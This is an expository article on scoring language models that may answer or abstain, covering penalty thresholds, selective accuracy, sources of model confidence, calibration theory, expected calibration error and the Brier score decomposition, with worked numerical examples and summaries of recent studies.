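# Calibration and reliability scores when a language model may answer or abstain

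## Answering, abstaining and stating confidence

A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that writes a reply to the text it receives. Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Most benchmarks count only the correct answers. Some also let the model decline a question, which researchers call abstention, and count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. A reliability score is any score that uses only those three counts.

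A model's confidence is a number from 0 to 1 that accompanies an answer and gives the probability that the answer is correct. Readers can trust that number if the model is calibrated, meaning that it is right on 80% of the answers to which it attaches 0.8, on 60% of those to which it attaches 0.6, and so on for every value. A model's reliability score can improve while its calibration gets worse, and vice versa, so a good reliability score doesn't show that the model's confidence can be trusted, though readers often assume it does.

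### One question through the test

One of the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark is about the years in which Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. In an answer-or-abstain test, the model receives a question like this, sometimes with a note explaining the scoring. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) added such a note to 1,000 questions from two other trivia collections. In one version, Moon told the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below 75%, and that abstaining would earn 75% of the credit.

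The model replies with an answer or with some form of "I don't know". A grader, in Moon's case another language model working from a marking template, then classifies the reply as correct, wrong or abstained. Because replies are free text, the grader has to judge whether the model abstained, and graders differ. On 240 randomly chosen replies, Moon's main grader agreed with carefully checked labels 97.1% of the time. A simpler program, which matched answers against a list and looked for an abstention phrase in the first sentence, agreed 83.8% of the time.

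Collecting a model's stated confidence takes an extra step, which many tests omit. Moon asked each question again with an instruction never to abstain, to get an answer even where the model would otherwise have declined, and then asked the model in a second turn how probable it was that this answer was correct. Every question in a test that allows abstention has one of three outcomes, but it has a confidence number only if the evaluator collected one.

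The wording of the prompt can greatly change how often a model abstains. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models with the 75% rule, then added one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain". This raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should raise it. A high abstention rate may therefore reflect the format of the prompt more than any estimate by the model of its chance of being correct.

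### Why tests began to allow "I don't know"

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew the date. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Ordinary grading gives one mark for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so those wrong dates lose no marks. A date picked at random has about one chance in 365 of earning the mark, and "I don't know" has none. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a blind guess earns a quarter of a mark on average. Kalai and colleagues proved that abstaining is never the best reply under this grading, because whatever the model believes about a question, at least one possible answer has some chance of being right. Only one of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave any credit for expressing uncertainty,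 and it gave little.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) measured the incentive in a follow-up experiment, reported in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They had several models answer each SimpleQA question twice, judge whether the two answers agreed, and abstain if they did not. For OpenAI's GPT-5, this lowered accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42. With one point deducted for each wrong answer, it raised the score from 0.05 to 0.28. These figures imply that wrong answers fell from about 44% of questions to about 14%, yet a developer judging by accuracy alone would have rejected the change.

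### The penalty and the threshold

The usual remedy is to charge for errors. Let a correct answer earn 1, a wrong one cost L and an abstention earn 0, and let p be the probability that the model's best answer is correct. Answering then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p)L.

Answering pays when this is at least 0. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + L) ≥ L, so the model should answer when

p ≥ t, where t = L/(1 + L).

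When p = t, answering and abstaining have the same expected score. The table lists the thresholds for common penalties and the average score from answering a question the model has an 80% chance of getting right.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Average score from answering at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −1.0 |

The same answer is worth giving at a penalty of 3 and worth withholding at a penalty of 9. (The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues prints the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2. It should be 3; a penalty of 2 puts the threshold at two thirds.)

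Some tests reward abstention instead of punishing errors. Moon's prompt, for example, gave 1 for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. The best decision is the same as when errors are punished, because subtracting t from all three values and dividing by 1 − t gives 1, 0 and −L. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, generalizes this to any rewards C for a correct answer, A for an abstention and W for a wrong answer, where C > A > W. The threshold is then (A − W)/(C − W). Two scoring schemes with the same threshold always rank models in the same order.

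The rule predates language models and goes back to Chow (1970). *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, a paper on pattern recognition, derived the best policy for a system allowed to reject an input. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) assigns a loss of 1 to an error and c to a rejection, so the system should reject whenever the probability of its best guess is at most 1 − c. A penalty of 3 corresponds to c = 0.25. Some school examinations, including India's engineering entrance examination and earlier versions of the American SAT, have long deducted marks for wrong answers and told candidates so.

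A system could instead be asked to answer as many questions as possible while keeping its error rate under a limit, or to make as few errors as possible while answering a fixed share. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved that the best policy in each case is also to answer when the risk of error is below some cutoff. To answer the safest 60% of questions, a system only needs to rank them correctly by risk, but when a stated penalty fixes the cutoff as a probability, it needs the actual probability of error for each question.

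A language model taking the test has only an estimate of p, its chance of being right, so it can misjudge when to answer. Suppose the penalty is 3 and the model puts its chance at 0.9 when the true figure is 0.6. It answers, expecting to gain 0.6 of a mark, and on average loses 0.6 of a mark. In the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, all four models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 when they answered in the ordinary way, although the prompt stated the rule. They would have scored higher by declining every question. Kalai and colleagues call this overconfidence, which is one explanation. Another is that a model estimates its chances well but does not apply the stated threshold, and Moon's results on prompt wording make that plausible.

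### Coverage and selective accuracy

Coverage and selective accuracy summarise the three counts. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are right. Many papers report selective risk, which for right-or-wrong grading is 1 minus selective accuracy. If a model abstains on every question, its coverage is 0 and its selective accuracy is undefined.

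Suppose a model faces 100 questions, gets 45 right and 15 wrong, and declines 40. Its coverage is 60/100 = 0.6 and its selective accuracy is 45/60 = 0.75. At a penalty of 1 it scores 45 − 15 = 30 points. At a penalty of 3 it scores 45 − 45 = 0, the same as declining every question, and at a penalty of 9 it scores 45 − 135 = −90. It breaks even at a penalty of 3 because the threshold t for that penalty is 0.75, which equals its selective accuracy. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives the general rule that the score per question is proportional to coverage × (selective accuracy − t).

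Selective accuracy can hide poor choices, though, because it is an average. Suppose 40 of those 60 answers were certain to be right and the other 20 each had a one-in-four chance, which yields the 5 remaining correct answers. At a penalty of 3, the 40 certain answers earn 40 points and the other 20 lose a net 40. The model should have declined all 20, but the three counts would not show this.

A model that attempts fewer questions usually gets a larger fraction of them right, because it tends to skip the ones it is less sure of. Ordinary accuracy, the fraction of all questions answered correctly, doesn't separate how many questions a model attempts from how often those attempts are right. In the SimpleQA results for 2024 models that Ravikumar reproduces, GPT-4o got 38.2% of all questions right and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9%. But GPT-4o attempted 99% of the questions and was right on about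 39% of those, while Claude attempted 65% and was right on about 44%.

### Abstention is not refusal

A model may also decline a question that it could answer, because a policy forbids the answer, as with instructions for making a nerve agent. The literature does not always distinguish this from declining because of doubt about the answer. The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention as any refusal to answer, including a refusal on grounds of harm. In its scheme, a system declines if the question is not answerable enough, if the model is not confident enough, or if the question or the reply conflicts with human values.

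For measuring reliability, it is useful to define abstention narrowly, as declining to answer because the answer may be wrong. Declining for reasons of safety or policy is a refusal. Ravikumar makes the same distinction and leaves refusals to safety benchmarks. If a model refuses ten questions in a hundred on policy grounds and the grader counts them as abstentions, coverage drops by ten percentage points and the model looks less confident in its knowledge than it is. Declining a question that the model has no way to answer, such as what time it is when the model has no clock, counts as abstention because any answer would be a guess.

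Hedged replies are harder to classify. Wen and colleagues count "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." as partial abstention, but a grader with three categories has to choose one. In the 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues call the three-category scheme a "false trichotomy" but defend it as better than having no category for "I don't know".

### Where a confidence number comes from

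Evaluators get a confidence from a language model in three main ways. They can use token probabilities, which the model computes for each word or word fragment it might write next. They take these either for the answer itself or for the word "true" when they ask the model whether the answer is correct. They can also ask the same question several times and use the share of replies that agree. If three attempts give three different birthdays, each date gets a confidence of one third. Or they can ask the model to state its confidence as a number, such as 80%.

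All three produce a number between 0 and 1, but being in that range doesn't make it a probability of being correct. Wen and colleagues cite several studies in which the numbers that models write are too high, and others that cast doubt on token probabilities after a model has been trained to be an assistant. Moon treats the probability of "true" as a raw signal, and converts it into a probability of being correct only by using questions whose answers have already been graded.

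A test that records both a model's decisions to answer or abstain and its stated confidence can measure two things. The first is whether the model answers the questions on which its chance of being correct reaches the threshold and declines the rest. The second is whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right. In Ravikumar's example, a model that states 0.95 confidence in every answer and gets 70% of them right is overconfident, while one that states 0.5 and gets half of them right is well calibrated, although it gets a smaller share right.

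## What a model's confidence should mean

Suppose an evaluator asks a language model for the birthday of a little-known mathematician. The birthday appears once in the model's training text, and the model replies "12 October". When the evaluator asks how likely that answer is to be correct, the model writes 0.7.

The evaluator then finds that, over the whole test, 55% of the answers that the model rated 0.7 are correct. When asked for the birthday ten more times, the model answers 12 October nine times. When the prompt states a scoring rule, the model answers at a threshold of 0.5 and declines at 0.75. Any of these figures could be called the model's confidence, and in this invented case they all differ.

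| Possible meaning of confidence | Figure for "12 October" | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that this answer is correct | 0.7, by the model's own estimate | The information the model has |
| Share correct among answers given the same number | 0.55 | The other questions in the test |
| Agreement between repeated attempts | 0.9 | How the model samples its replies |
| Threshold at which the model stops answering | Between 0.5 and 0.75 | The wording of the prompt |

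### The probability that this answer is correct

The mathematician's birthday is fixed, so 12 October is either right or wrong. A probability between 0 and 1 can only describe someone's information about it. Dawid (2014) calls this personal probability in *On Individual Risk*, a survey of what a probability for a single case can mean. It depends on the event, whoever assesses it and the information they have.

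If the true date is 21 October, an archivist holding the birth certificate would give 12 October a probability near 0. The model's 0.7 could still be sensible, because the model has only what it learned in training and the text of the prompt. If the evaluator pasted the certificate into the prompt, the sensible probability for the model would also drop to near 0.

On this reading, the confidence number describes only one answer. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes confidence in a specific answer from uncertainty, which is how widely belief spreads over all possible answers. If one model gives 12 October and 13 October a probability of 0.5 each, and another gives 12 October 0.5 but spreads the rest over fifty other dates, both are equally confident in 12 October, but the second is far more uncertain.

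When a wrong answer carries a fixed penalty, the average score from answering depends only on the probability that the given answer is correct. Hu and colleagues say uncertainty should guide abstention, but under this scoring rule, two models whose answers are equally likely to be correct should make the same choice, even if one spreads its probability over two dates and the other over fifty-one. The spread matters more for deciding what to do next, since two dates are easier to check than fifty-one.

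### The share correct among answers given the same number

One answer about a birthday can't show whether 0.7 was the right confidence. Van Fraassen (1983), in *Calibration*, gives the example of a forecaster who announces a 0.8 chance of rain and "need not look ashamed" if the day stays dry. Similarly, if the true date is 21 October, the model's answer is wrong, but that doesn't make its confidence wrong, because 0.7 left a 30% chance of error.

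Calibration is a property of many answers together, so testing it requires many answers. Dawid applied the idea to weather forecasts in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). He saw it as an advantage that forecasts only have to match the long-run frequencies, so nobody has to work out the "true" probability of rain on a particular day.

Matching the frequencies is a weak requirement, however. Dawid pointed out that a forecaster who always announces the long-run frequency of rain meets it. A model that gets 45% of a test right and writes 0.45 beside every answer also meets it, although the 0.45 beside "12 October" then carries no information about the mathematician. In *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985), the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld warned that scoring forecasters on calibration over a short run gives them a reason to quote the more predictable frequency of a broad class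 instead of using what they know about the particular case.

Van Fraassen proved that a forecaster who sorts every case into exactly one class and announces the true frequency for that class is perfectly calibrated, however coarse or fine the classes are. The cases for which the forecaster announces r all come from classes with frequency r, so the frequency among them is also r. Forecasters who use different classes can therefore give different probabilities for the same cases and all be perfectly calibrated.

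A question about someone's birthday belongs to many classes. A model might correctly answer 45% of all questions, 30% of birthday questions, and 10% of questions about birthdays that appear only once in its training text. It could give an answer such as "12 October" a confidence of 0.45, 0.3 or 0.1, depending on how finely it sorts the questions, and be perfectly calibrated over the test in each case. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

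Switching between classes can also produce inconsistent probabilities. In van Fraassen's example, a person in Toronto consults an almanac and puts the chance of rain or snow today at one in five, then looks out at a cold December sky and puts the chance of snow at one in three. Snow can't be more likely than "rain or snow". A model would make the same mistake if it assigned 0.7 to "12 October" in one reply and 0.6 to "some day in October" in another.

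Calibration also depends on which questions the model is asked, so a claim that a model is calibrated is incomplete unless it specifies them. Suppose a model answers 200 questions about people's birthdays, each with a confidence of 0.8. It gets 95 of 100 right for famous people and 65 of 100 right for obscure ones. Its overall accuracy is 160 out of 200, or 80%, so it appears perfectly calibrated. If the evaluator drops the famous people from the test, accuracy falls to 65% and the model is overconfident by 15 percentage points, even though its answers haven't changed.

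One response is to require calibration on subsets too. Dawid's 1982 theorem concerns a forecaster whose probabilities are consistent with one another and who learns each outcome before making the next forecast. Such a forecaster must be certain of being calibrated in the long run on any subset of cases chosen without looking at the outcomes. Dawid saw this as an embarrassment for the theory, since no realistic forecaster is that sure. But an evaluator can still use such subsets, for example by checking calibration on birthdays alone, or on obscure birthdays alone.

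As the groups get narrower, the long-run share of correct answers in each group comes close to the probability that a single answer is correct. In a 2014 survey, Dawid concludes that if the groups may use everything in a given body of information, requiring confidence to match the share correct in every group fixes essentially one value for each individual case. That value depends on the information, though, and usually nobody can compute it. An evaluator runs out of data long before the groups are that narrow, because three questions about obscure birthdays are too few to give a meaningful share correct.

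A language model taking a test also differs from a weather forecaster in that nobody tells it the results as it goes. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) reviews theorems showing that, without feedback, an assessor with consistent probabilities should expect to be calibrated on a set of similar events only if it regards them as independent.

Suppose a model learned 100 birthdays from a single almanac that has an 80% chance of being genuine and a 20% chance of being entirely made up. The model can reasonably assign each birthday a confidence of 0.8, but it will get nearly all of them right or nearly all of them wrong, not 80% right. A bad calibration result can therefore come from one shared source of error, and an evaluator learns little more from a hundred such questions than from one.

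### How often the model repeats its answer

Agreement between attempts is easy to measure because it doesn't require the correct answer, but for the same reason it can't guarantee correctness. If the one document that mentioned the mathematician had the date wrong, the model may give 12 October in all ten attempts, so that agreement is 1 even though every answer is wrong.

Low agreement among a model's repeated answers to a question is more informative than high agreement. If the question has one correct answer, the model can't be right more often than it gives its most common answer. For example, if ten attempts produce ten different dates, at most one is right. High agreement doesn't guarantee a minimum accuracy, because the most common answer may be wrong.

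Models do sometimes repeat their mistakes. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) put 100 trivia questions to two families of models and generated three extra answers to each. One family made nine errors, and in four of those all three extra answers agreed with the error. The other made eight errors, two of them with unanimous agreement. These numbers are very small, but they show that a unanimous answer can be wrong.

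### Training models to predict their own accuracy

If agreement and correctness can separate, perhaps training can teach a model to report the probability of being correct. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, tried this with ten fairly small open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. They used multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic, because the probabilities that a model gives to the options yield both quantities exactly. Accuracy on a question is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. Output consistency is

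1 − H / log M,

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. Consistency is 0 if the model gives every option the same probability and 1 if it puts everything on one. With four options, a model that puts 0.97 on a wrong option and 0.01 on each of the others has a consistency of about 0.88 and an accuracy of 0.01.

Yax and colleagues trained each model to predict its accuracy on a question before answering it, reading the prediction from a small component attached to the model's internal activity. They tested the models on whole categories of question left out of training. Before training, the models' written confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.73. Some of that gain could come from reading the prediction from internal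 activity instead of written text.

Whether the predictions were closer to a measure of consistency or of accuracy depended on the subject. For one model, Qwen3.5-9B, predictions on unfamiliar medical topics had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model greatly overestimated its accuracy on questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. It also never predicted less than 25%, the accuracy expected from random guessing among four options, although its accuracy on many questions was lower. On arithmetic, its predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

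The likely reason is that the arithmetic test problems closely resembled the training problems, while the medical test covered new specialties. When Yax and colleagues tested models trained on arithmetic on science or medicine, the models' predictions also went back to tracking consistency. Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more the prediction resembled consistency rather than accuracy.

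So the models seem to have learned a general ability to detect how concentrated their own answers are, and a narrower ability to recognize the kinds of question they tend to get wrong. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, with no internal sign of the error. If so, self-assessment would work poorly for the mathematician's birthday. Unless training had included very similar birthdays, the model's confidence would mostly reflect how concentrated its answers were on 12 October. Looking up the date would add information about whether it was right, but asking the model again would not.

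The experiment tested small, compressed models that answered without written reasoning, so larger models that reason at length may do better. Correlation with accuracy also doesn't establish calibration, because predictions that were all 0.2 too high would still correlate perfectly.

### Which source of confidence works best

*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) compared sources of confidence on a much larger scale, using 685,000 responses from up to 20 open-weight models to seven sets of science and mathematics questions.

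Müller and colleagues began with token probabilities, here meaning the probability that a model gives to the letter of its chosen option. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, was associated with worse calibration in most model families. Many tuned models put nearly all their probability on one letter for almost every question, so their confidence barely varied. Among models that write out their reasoning first, gpt-oss and Magistral showed the same pattern, while the probabilities of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 stayed spread out and were about as well calibrated as before tuning, or better. They suspect that differences in training explain this split, but could not test it without access to the training set-ups.

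They then applied four methods to the same stored long answers: the confidence number the model wrote, the probability it assigned to "true", a score built from the probabilities of individual words, and agreement among ten attempts. Only agreement was well calibrated. The written numbers clustered on a few high values, and in instruction-tuned models they showed no relation to accuracy.

A model can be close to calibrated and still repeat the same wrong answer every time it is sampled. Suppose its samples agree unanimously on each of 100 questions, and 97 of the answers are right. Its confidence of 1 is close to its accuracy of 0.97, but the three wrong answers also have a confidence of 1. Calibration describes the 100 answers as a group and doesn't show which three are wrong.

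Meyer and colleagues found a different order. For each measure, they calculated the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher number than a randomly chosen wrong one. In the two model families, this chance was 0.956 and 0.937 for written confidence, against 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three extra attempts.

The two studies don't directly conflict, because separating right answers from wrong ones requires only a good ranking, whereas calibration requires scores to match how often answers are correct. The studies also used different tasks and numbers of attempts. Meyer and colleagues used short trivia, recorded 17 errors, and counted how many of three attempts matched, so agreement could take only four values. Müller and colleagues used long scientific answers and ten attempts. Current evidence favors agreement for calibration on hard reasoning questions, while written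 confidence may rank short factual answers better. Neither study shows that one source of confidence is best for every model and task.

### Thresholds stated in the prompt

An evaluator can also observe whether the model answers or abstains, without using a confidence number. In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues proposed that benchmarks state the threshold t, which they call a confidence target, and the matching penalty in each question's instructions. Earlier tests had mostly applied such penalties without mentioning them.

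Stating the target makes the comparison between models fairer. If the penalty is secret, the ranking depends on its size, with higher penalties favouring models that abstain more often, and no model is best under every penalty unless it is always right. If the model is given the target t, the best policy is always to answer when the chance of being correct is at least t and abstain otherwise. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration, though their preprint mistakenly says the model abstains when its chance is above the target. The targets can be arbitrary or even random, since the model only has to respond correctly to whichever one it receives.

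Kalai and colleagues kept the proposal in the version they published in *Nature* in 2026. They call a question with a stated scoring rule an "open rubric" question, and good performance across penalties "controllable abstention". They acknowledge that stating the rule makes a test less like ordinary use, because people rarely state a threshold when they use a model.

Kalai and colleagues suggest auditing behavioural calibration by comparing rates of correct and wrong answers across thresholds. One way is to look at the answers a model adds each time the threshold falls. The figures below are for an invented model and 100 questions, and assume that the model still answers every question it answered at a stricter threshold.

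| Stated threshold | Answered | Correct | Answers added | Correct among those added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 29 | – | – |
| 0.75 | 45 | 41 | 15 | 12 (80%) |
| 0.5 | 70 | 50 | 25 | 9 (36%) |

The model withheld 15 answers at a threshold of 0.9 but gave them at 0.75, so its chance of being right on each should lie between those values. It got 80% of them right, which is within that range. The 25 answers it added at 0.5 should be right between 50% and 75% of the time, but only 36% were. The model should have kept declining many of those questions. Checking only overall accuracy at 0.5 would miss this, because 50 of the 70 answers were correct, and 71% is well above the threshold. To find out whether the model also declined questions it should have answered, the evaluator would need its best guess for every question it declined.

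The threshold at which a model stops answering is still an unreliable guide to its probability of being right. In Moon's experiments, one line about the format of the reply could greatly change how often a model abstained, and models often do not act on the confidence they state. The answer can also change with the confidence target. Kalai and colleagues want the model to give the most useful response that meets the target. Asked for a birthday, it might say "12 October" at a target of 0.5 and "sometime in autumn" at 0.9. Both replies may be well judged, but they are different claims with different chances of being true.

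### A working definition

Confidence should be the probability that the given answer is correct, relative to the information the model has when it gives that answer.

The definition has to name one proposition because several similar ones have different probabilities. For example, the models that Yax and colleagues trained predicted, before answering a question, how likely they were to get it right. Suppose a model answers 12 October in 60% of attempts and 21 October in the other 40%, and that, given its information, these dates have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2 of being correct. Before it answers, the chance that its next reply is correct is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5. Once it has answered 12 October, its confidence in that answer should be 0.7. The evaluator also has to decide in advance what counts as correct, such as whether "October" is enough.

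This is also the number needed to decide whether to answer. At a confidence of 0.7, a model should answer if the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 and abstain if it is 3. Someone who used the 0.9 agreement instead would answer even at a penalty of 3. If the true chance of being correct were 0.7, each such answer would lose 0.2 marks on average (0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2).

Calibrated confidence scores can still be unhelpful for deciding which answers to accept. If 45% of a model's answers are right and it gives every answer a confidence of 0.45, it is perfectly calibrated. But a reader who accepts only answers with a confidence of at least 0.5 would reject them all, including those that are almost certainly right. A good confidence score must also differ between answers that the reader should treat differently.

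A numerical confidence also lets each reader apply a threshold that suits their purpose, whereas a model that only answers or abstains applies the same threshold for everyone. A wrong birthday matters more in an obituary than in a pub quiz, so a confidence of 0.7 might be enough for the quiz but not for the obituary.

The way to test a model's confidence is still to compare it with the long-run share of its answers that are correct. Agreement among repeated answers, token probabilities and the model's own statements of confidence can all help estimate that share, provided that evaluators check the estimates against graded answers.

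### Is a written number only text?

A language model produces the characters "70%" in the same way as any other text. Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, argue that a model has learned how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do, so any calibration must come from outside the model, by adjusting its numbers against graded examples. All three are affiliated with the company Duo Dimensio, and their paper argues for a rival kind of model, but the objection still deserves an answer.

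Calibration is how well stated probabilities match results, so an evaluator can test it without knowing what produced the probabilities. Dawid noted that weather forecasters need no explicit model behind their probabilities, and cited a study that found experienced forecasters well calibrated on the whole. If 70% of the answers a language model marks 70% are right on the questions that matter to a reader, the reader can use that number, even if the model learned to give such numbers by imitation.

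Written confidence often fails that test, but this may be correctable. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that written confidence differed from accuracy by an average of 0.16 to 0.27, depending on the model. The researchers then replaced the written values with new ones fitted to graded questions, without changing their order, and the gap fell to between 0.005 and 0.032.

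A small gap after such a correction proves little by itself, since replacing every value with the model's average accuracy would also close it. The corrected numbers also helped predict when each model would abstain, even after the researchers controlled for a separate measure of its confidence, which is stronger evidence. In the trivia study by Meyer and colleagues, written confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well. Together, these results suggest that written confidence can carry information about an answer.

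Vandeventer and colleagues are right that the correction comes from outside, and it may not hold elsewhere. Dawid warned that a forecaster whose corrected numbers match the overall frequencies can still be miscalibrated on particular selections of cases. Confidence values also depend on how the evaluator words the prompt. When Meyer and colleagues asked for confidence in the same answers using differently worded but equivalent prompts, the values moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average. At a threshold of 0.8, these changes reversed between 4% and 9% of the decisions. A calibration result therefore applies to a model together with the prompt used to elicit its confidence, and calibration needs to be tested again when that prompt changes.

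## Calibration and expected calibration error

A model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if, for every confidence value p that it uses, a share p of the answers with that value are correct:

P(correct | confidence = p) = p.

Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, define calibration this way for a stated population of cases.

No real model meets the condition exactly, so evaluators need to measure how far a model misses it. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), the average distance between confidence and accuracy:

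ECE = average of | P(correct | confidence) − confidence |.

Nobody can observe the probability inside that formula, because each answer is simply right or wrong. Evaluators therefore sort the answers into groups with similar confidence, called bins, and use the share correct in each bin as an estimate. Ten bins of equal width (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) are a common choice. With N answers in total and n answers in bin b,

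ECE = Σ (n/N) × | accuracy in b − mean confidence in b |,

where the sum runs over all the bins. A value of 0 is best.

### A worked case

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and uses only three confidence values.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 40 | 0.8 | 0.1 too high | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 18 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 8 | 0.4 | 0.1 too low | 0.02 |

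The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.07, so the model's confidence is off by seven percentage points on average.

ECE doesn't show whether a model's confidence is too high or too low, but comparing its mean confidence with its overall accuracy does. Here the mean confidence is 0.69 and the accuracy is 0.66, so the model is slightly overconfident, by 0.03. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) report this signed gap alongside ECE in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. They subtract confidence from accuracy, so overconfidence is negative.

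The signed gap is smaller than the ECE because the 0.05 of overconfidence and the 0.02 of underconfidence partly cancel. Overconfidence and underconfidence can also cancel completely. If a model gives half its answers a confidence of 0.9 and the other half 0.5, and gets 70% of each half right, its signed gap is 0 and its ECE is 0.2.

Calculating expected calibration error requires a confidence and a grade for each included question, so when a test allows abstention, the result also depends on how the evaluator treats unanswered questions.

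### Zero error without any information

A model that gives every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy, such as 0.42 if it gets 42% right, has an ECE of 0, but its confidence can't help a reader pick out the right answers.

The constant-confidence model lacks discrimination, meaning that its confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones. Meyer and colleagues used a ranking measure, the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. If ties count as half, the constant-confidence model scores 0.5 on this measure, the same as guessing. The model in the worked case scores about 0.68, although its ECE is worse.

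Good discrimination doesn't imply good calibration either. Halving all the model's confidence values in the worked case would preserve their order, and therefore the discrimination score of 0.68, but would raise the ECE from 0.07 to 0.315.

Constant confidence can also give a lower ECE than a standard calibration method. In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) tested an image classifier that was right on 85% of its test images and had an ECE of 0.094. Temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by one fitted number, lowered the ECE to 0.026. Replacing every confidence value with the classifier's average accuracy on 10,000 other images lowered it to 0.0018.

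Neither correction changed any of the classifier's answers, so accuracy stayed the same. Chidambaram and Ge found that many influential papers compared methods on accuracy and ECE alone. Anyone who did that here would have chosen constant confidence, which removed all the information from the confidence values. The Brier score did reflect this loss, worsening from 0.227 to 0.275 with constant confidence, whereas it improved slightly to 0.220 with temperature scaling.

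### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness, where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Chidambaram and Ge used a version that covers every possible image label.

The score rewards honest confidence. If an answer has a probability p of being correct and the model states c, the expected score is

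p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)².

The first term doesn't depend on c, and the second is smallest when c = p. Overstating the probability by 0.1 adds the same penalty as understating it by 0.1.

In 1973, the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score splits into three parts. Group the answers by their exact confidence value, and let c be the confidence in a group, a the accuracy in that group and m the accuracy over all answers. Then

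Brier score = average of (c − a)² − average of (a − m)² + m(1 − m),

where each average gives a group weight in proportion to its size. The first part is the calibration term. It uses the same gaps as ECE but squares them. The second part, resolution, measures how much accuracy differs between groups, and it lowers the score. The third, uncertainty, depends only on overall accuracy.

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a simple way to calculate the parts. In the worked case, the Brier score is 0.207. If the evaluator replaces each confidence value with the accuracy of its group (0.8, 0.6 and 0.4), the score falls to 0.200. The difference, 0.007, is the calibration term. If the evaluator instead replaces every value with the overall accuracy of 0.66, the score is 0.2244, which is the uncertainty. The resolution is the difference between the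 last two scores, 0.0244. Putting the parts together gives

0.007 − 0.0244 + 0.2244 = 0.207.

*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) calls a forecast useful if its resolution is larger than its calibration term, because it then scores better than a forecast that always states the average. That condition holds here, since the resolution is 0.0244 and the calibration term is 0.007.

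### Why a better Brier score need not mean better calibration

In the worked case, for example, the model has a Brier score of 0.207 and an ECE of 0.07, while always stating 0.66 would give a worse Brier score of 0.2244 but an ECE of 0. The model's Brier score is better because it gains more from resolution than it loses from miscalibration. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, notes more generally that when two forecasts are both miscalibrated, the score alone can't show which is better calibrated, because one forecast's poor calibration may be offset by the other's poor resolution.

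Differences in accuracy can also make Brier scores misleading when comparing models' calibration. Weather forecasters who predict rain for the same days all have the same uncertainty term in their Brier scores, because they can't affect the weather. For a language model, the event being predicted is that its own answer is correct, so each model has its own uncertainty term. A model that gets 95% of its answers right and always states 0.85 has an ECE of 0.1 and a Brier score of 0.0575. A model that gets 42% right and always states 0.42 has an ECE of 0 but a much worse Brier score of 0.2436.

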